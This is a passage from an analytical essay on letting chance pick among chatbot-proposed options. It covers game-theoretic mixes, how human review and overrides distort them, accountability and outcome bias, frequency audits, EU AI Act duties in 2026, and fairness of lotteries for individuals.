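A client could avoid all this by telling nobody how it decides. Some security methods depend on this kind of secrecy. Kantor and Roberts (2025), in *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues*, found that many venues select every *n*th visitor for extra screening and treat this as random. They explain how three people could defeat it. One goes through security, counts the visitors between selections, and phones the other two, who swap places if the one with the weapon would be selected next.

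According to *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024), people who plan patrols with game theory assume in their models that the intruder already knows everything about the patrol, so they don't rely on secrecy of this kind.

Secrecy does have legitimate uses. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that looks for signs of fraud, which evaders would learn to avoid if it published them. But a tax authority keeps its rules on its own computers, whereas a client that follows a popular chatbot has an opponent who can query the same chatbot. It is also hard for the client to hide for long that it follows the chatbot. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the appliance maker does what the chatbot recommends. It then finds that the company's last six choices, each between two options, all match the most common answer from the rival's surrogate model. If a company that follows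 the chatbot would match 83% of the time and any other company half the time, the six matches raise the rival's estimate from 10% to about 70%.

Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an enemy will eventually learn how a cipher works, so they try to make its security depend only on the key, which is easy to change. A client that draws its decisions from an equilibrium mix can likewise use a new seed for each one. A client that depends on hiding its use of a chatbot has to find a new way of deciding once its rival finds out.

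## Can people oversee and answer for advice chosen by chance?

A company that lets a random draw pick a city will probably want someone to check the result before it signs a lease. That check can make the choice more predictable. Suppose the draw picks each of two equally good cities half the time, but a reviewer dislikes one and rejects it half the times it comes up. Each rejection leads to a new draw, which is reviewed the same way. The disliked city is drawn and accepted in 25% of draws and the other city in 50%, so the company ends up with the other city two-thirds of the time. An opponent that learns the reviewer's taste can guess the choice correctly that often, even if the random generator is perfect and the opponent has never queried the model.

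If option *i* comes up with probability *p*ᵢ and the reviewer approves a share *a*ᵢ of its draws, its final probability is

*p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / (sum over all options *j* of *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ)

The mix stays intact only if the reviewer approves every option at the same rate. Reviewers probably won't, because the most alarming option will attract the most objections. In the example of the three unequal roads, an ambush on the mountain road destroys four lorries, and the best mix uses that road on one trip in seven. If a cautious officer rejects half of the mountain draws, the probabilities for the valley, bridge and mountain become 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. A well-informed ambusher then destroys an average of 0.62 lorries per trip, up from 0.57. If the officer rejects every mountain draw, the average rises to 0.67.

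### Approving the mix beforehand

Alternatively, the reviewer can approve the list of permitted actions and their probabilities before the draw. The reviewer has to decide whether they would accept each option if it came up. An officer who would never send a convoy over the mountain has to object at this stage, and the planner can then work out how many more lorries would be lost without that route. Without the mountain, the best mix is 2/3 valley and 1/3 bridge, which loses about a tenth of a lorry more per trip. That may be acceptable if the estimate of four lorries left out, say, how hard it would be to rescue the drivers.

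An advantage of approving each action is that someone can respond to facts that arrive late, such as by stopping a convoy when a flood washes out the bridge overnight. But drawing again from the old mix after a rejection can be a mistake. The army with one plane and three targets worth 4, 2 and 1 has a best plan that never attacks the least valuable target. If fog hides the target worth 4, and both sides know it, an army that redraws until something else comes up will attack the target worth 2 every time, and the enemy's gun will be there. A recalculated mix would attack the target worth 2 a third of the time and the target worth 1 two-thirds of the time, for an average of 2/3.

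An organisation can therefore keep an emergency stop, as long as the reviewer records the new fact that justified using it and someone recalculates the mix before the next draw. The record also helps auditors spot a biased reviewer. If a reviewer were rejecting half of the mountain draws, an auditor who saw only the convoy's routes would need more than 150 trips to notice. With a log of the rejections, the bias would be fairly obvious within a few dozen trips.

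One advance approval may cover hundreds of trips, and an error in the estimates is repeated until somebody checks them again, so approvals should expire.

### What the company can tell its board

Suppose the appliance maker's eight-sided die lands on 6, which means Bristol, and a board member asks why the company is going there. The managing director can explain why the company randomized, how it estimated the earnings in each city, and why the chances were 3/8 for Leeds and 5/8 for Bristol. The director can also produce the record of the roll, but can give no further reason for choosing Bristol over Leeds.

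One can argue that this is enough, because the explanation covers every judgement that a person made, and the board can dispute any of them. There is no further reason for the choice of city, so supplying one would mean inventing it. If the rival also plays its equilibrium mix, both cities earn the company the same £281,250 on average, and a convincing argument for Bristol would be evidence that the figures were wrong. The record of the die is less satisfying than an ordinary chatbot reply but more accurate, because if one sampled token settled the city in that reply, the model would have written equally fluent reasons for the other city had it been picked instead.

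The case against is that people may be unable to challenge advice chosen by chance. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that explanations must let consumers challenge AI decisions effectively. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses on the Austrian social ministry's website, points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Someone who loses out in a properly conducted draw cannot dispute the draw itself. They could dispute the list of options, the estimates or the odds, but only if the organisation discloses them, and it may have commercial reasons not to. This objection is much stronger for a customer or an employee than for a board, which can ask for the figures.

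People can also use chance as an excuse. A manager who has to close one of two factories might toss a coin to avoid responsibility for an unpopular decision, even though one factory is plainly the better one to close. An adequate explanation therefore has to include why randomizing was justified.

### Blame after an unlucky draw

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know luck played a part. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In experiments Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated the thinking behind a medical decision or a gamble as better when the result was good, even though they had all the information the decision maker had.

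People are likely to judge randomized decisions this way. If both sides play their equilibrium mixes in the three-road game, the convoy meets an ambush on the mountain on one trip in 49. Over 100 trips, a planner who does everything right has an 87% chance of losing four lorries there at least once. Investigators will then ask why the planner sent a convoy down the road where an ambush does the most damage. A planner who expects that question will be tempted to avoid the mountain altogether, because losing a lorry in the valley is easier to justify, but that would make the convoys easier to ambush.

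It helps to write down the expected losses beforehand. If the approved plan states that about two ambushes on the mountain are likely in 100 trips, one ambush is no evidence of a mistake. But if there were six, the most likely explanation might be that someone is leaking the draws, since luck alone would produce that many less than 2% of the time.

People can reasonably be held responsible for every part of a randomized decision except the draw itself. Whoever approved the list accepted every outcome on it, including the worst. Someone also has to answer for the loss estimates, even if a language model drafted them, and someone has to answer for keeping the random number generator secure. If the planner sends the convoy down a different road from the one drawn, that is the planner's own decision and needs a reason like any other.

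### How many draws an auditor needs

An auditor can count how often each action was chosen and compare the totals with the stated odds. Foster proposed auditing language models' choices this way. With 200 draws from a stated 50/50 mix, the auditor might treat 115 or more of either option as a warning. A true 50/50 process would trigger that warning about 4% of the time, and a process that chose one option 60% of the time would trigger it about 79% of the time.

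The table shows roughly how many draws the auditor needs for an 80% chance of catching a habit, and how exploitable that habit is when the two options are equally good.

| Actual share of the favoured option | Draws needed | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 200 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.30 |

The most damaging habits are the quickest to find. But an auditor who only counts how often each option was chosen would pass a process that strictly alternates between the two, as some language models do, so the auditor should also test the order of the choices.

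The larger difficulty is that important decisions are rare. A company that opens one branch a year would take 200 years to produce 200 draws. A large organisation can partly solve this by pooling different kinds of decision. If each draw starts from a random number between 0 and 1, those numbers should be evenly spread whatever odds each decision used, so an auditor can test numbers from patrols, tenders and inspections together.

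For a single high-stakes decision, the auditor has to check the generator and the process instead. Running the generator a million times would quickly reveal an option that came up 50.2% of the time instead of 50%. But a generator may pass this test even if an opponent can guess its starting value, so the auditor also needs to know where that value comes from and who can see it. Finally, the auditor has to confirm that this program made the real draw, that it ran only once (which a sealed draw can prove), and that the organisation carried out the option drawn.

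Randomness inside a model makes it harder for reviewers to tell poor work from bad luck. Making the random draw outside the model removes that doubt about how the action was chosen, because the log records exactly what chance decided. Reviewers can then judge the model's options and estimates on their merits.

### EU law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logging, oversight and explanation, but most apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Choosing a city for a new branch is not on the list, so the appliance maker would have none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

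Those duties do not yet apply to anyone else either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

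Some transparency rules have been in force since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that they require developers to ensure, for example, that users know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rules do not affect how a client chooses between the options a chatbot has proposed.

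Once the high-risk rules apply, logging should cause the least trouble. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A record of the odds, the random number and the resulting action would fit these rules easily. But six months is short for a frequency audit. A weekly decision would produce only 26 draws, enough to detect a habit of choosing one option 80% of the time but probably not 60%.

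Human oversight is harder to reconcile with a fixed mix. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, "in any particular situation", to disregard, override or reverse its output, and using that power can distort the odds. But the article requires only that they have the power, so an organisation could comply while recording every override and recalculating the mix afterwards. The organisation might also argue that the AI system's output is the list of options and estimates, which a person approves before a separate random generator makes the draw. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, which a plain random generator does not do. A regulator could still treat the whole arrangement as one system.

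The right to an explanation is similarly open to argument. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly and adversely affected by a high-risk system's output can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The reasons for the odds and a record of the draw might be enough, or a court might want a reason specific to that person. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists the right as applying from 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then. It may have little effect afterwards too. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it is overshadowed by an equivalent right in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

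None of these articles mentions or forbids randomization. The closest thing to an obstacle may be Article 15 in the Act's original text, which AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) reproduces. It requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy and robustness. A system that keeps to its stated odds arguably meets this requirement, even though its individual results differ. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, which is easier with stated odds than with a chatbot's hidden sampling.

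The convoy planner is exempt from these requirements because the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text of Article 2 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* explains that public international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. The exemption is less clear for police work because, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns, national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A European police force that randomized its airport patrols might first have to establish which of the two it was protecting.

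### When chance falls on individuals

Random tax audits and safety inspections raise a question of fairness that convoys do not, because they burden people who may have done nothing wrong. The best-developed argument for randomizing decisions about individuals concerns benefits rather than burdens. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from the philosopher John Broome's theory that people can have claims to a good, based for instance on need or merit, and that these claims remain when someone else's is slightly stronger. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting it. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives both patients a chance.

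The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery could sometimes let someone with a very weak claim win, which would be very unfair. Jain and colleagues accept this and suggest giving some places outright to the people with the strongest claims, then holding a lottery among those near the cutoff. They tested this on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people, using a hypothetical programme that had places for a quarter of them and was meant for those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. When all the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk of this, about 63% went to the intended group. Drawing half the places by lot among people near the cutoff lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points.

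They also argue that lotteries limit the harm done when many organisations rely on the same software. If three employers each interview the top quarter of one shared ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview. If the applicants are equally good and each employer picks its quarter by its own lottery, 42% get none. In simulations with more than two decision makers, a weighted lottery near the cutoff lowered expected benefit by 2%, but over 20% fewer people were rejected by every decision maker.

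The main objection is that fairness means treating like cases alike. Jain and colleagues describe machine learning research that takes this view. When several equally accurate models disagree about a person, these researchers consider it unfair to let an arbitrary choice of model decide the outcome, and they propose reducing the disagreement or declining to predict. By the same reasoning, two equally risky restaurants should not be treated differently. But an inspector with time for only one of them can treat them identically only by giving them the same odds of inspection. Any fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, would burden the same restaurant every time, and the other would know that it would not be inspected.

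Equal odds have to be set deliberately. Jain and colleagues argue that the natural inconsistency of human judges is no substitute for a lottery, because bias can concentrate the bad results on people from marginalized groups. The same objection applies to a chatbot's sampling if its answers change with a person's name or the wording of a file.

The argument from claims also applies only partly to burdens, because the odds that deter cheating are not necessarily the odds that people deserve. Suppose a business caught evading tax loses £9,000. A business that would gain £1,000 if it isn't caught breaks even at an audit rate of 10%, and one that would gain £6,000 breaks even at 40%. To deter both, the tax authority must audit the second kind of business four times as often, so an honest owner is audited more because of an opportunity they never used.

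Jain and colleagues set a stricter limit on chance in criminal justice, because defendants do not compete for a fixed number of acquittals and a court has to decide each case on its own facts. By the same reasoning, a tax authority can choose at random which returns to audit, but it has to base its findings on what is in them.

Even a fair random draw will sometimes seem to single people out. If a tax authority audits 10% of a million taxpayers at random each year, about 1,000 of them will be audited three years running, and many will suspect they are being targeted. Exempting anyone audited the year before would prevent this, but 100,000 people each year would then know they could cheat without being audited.
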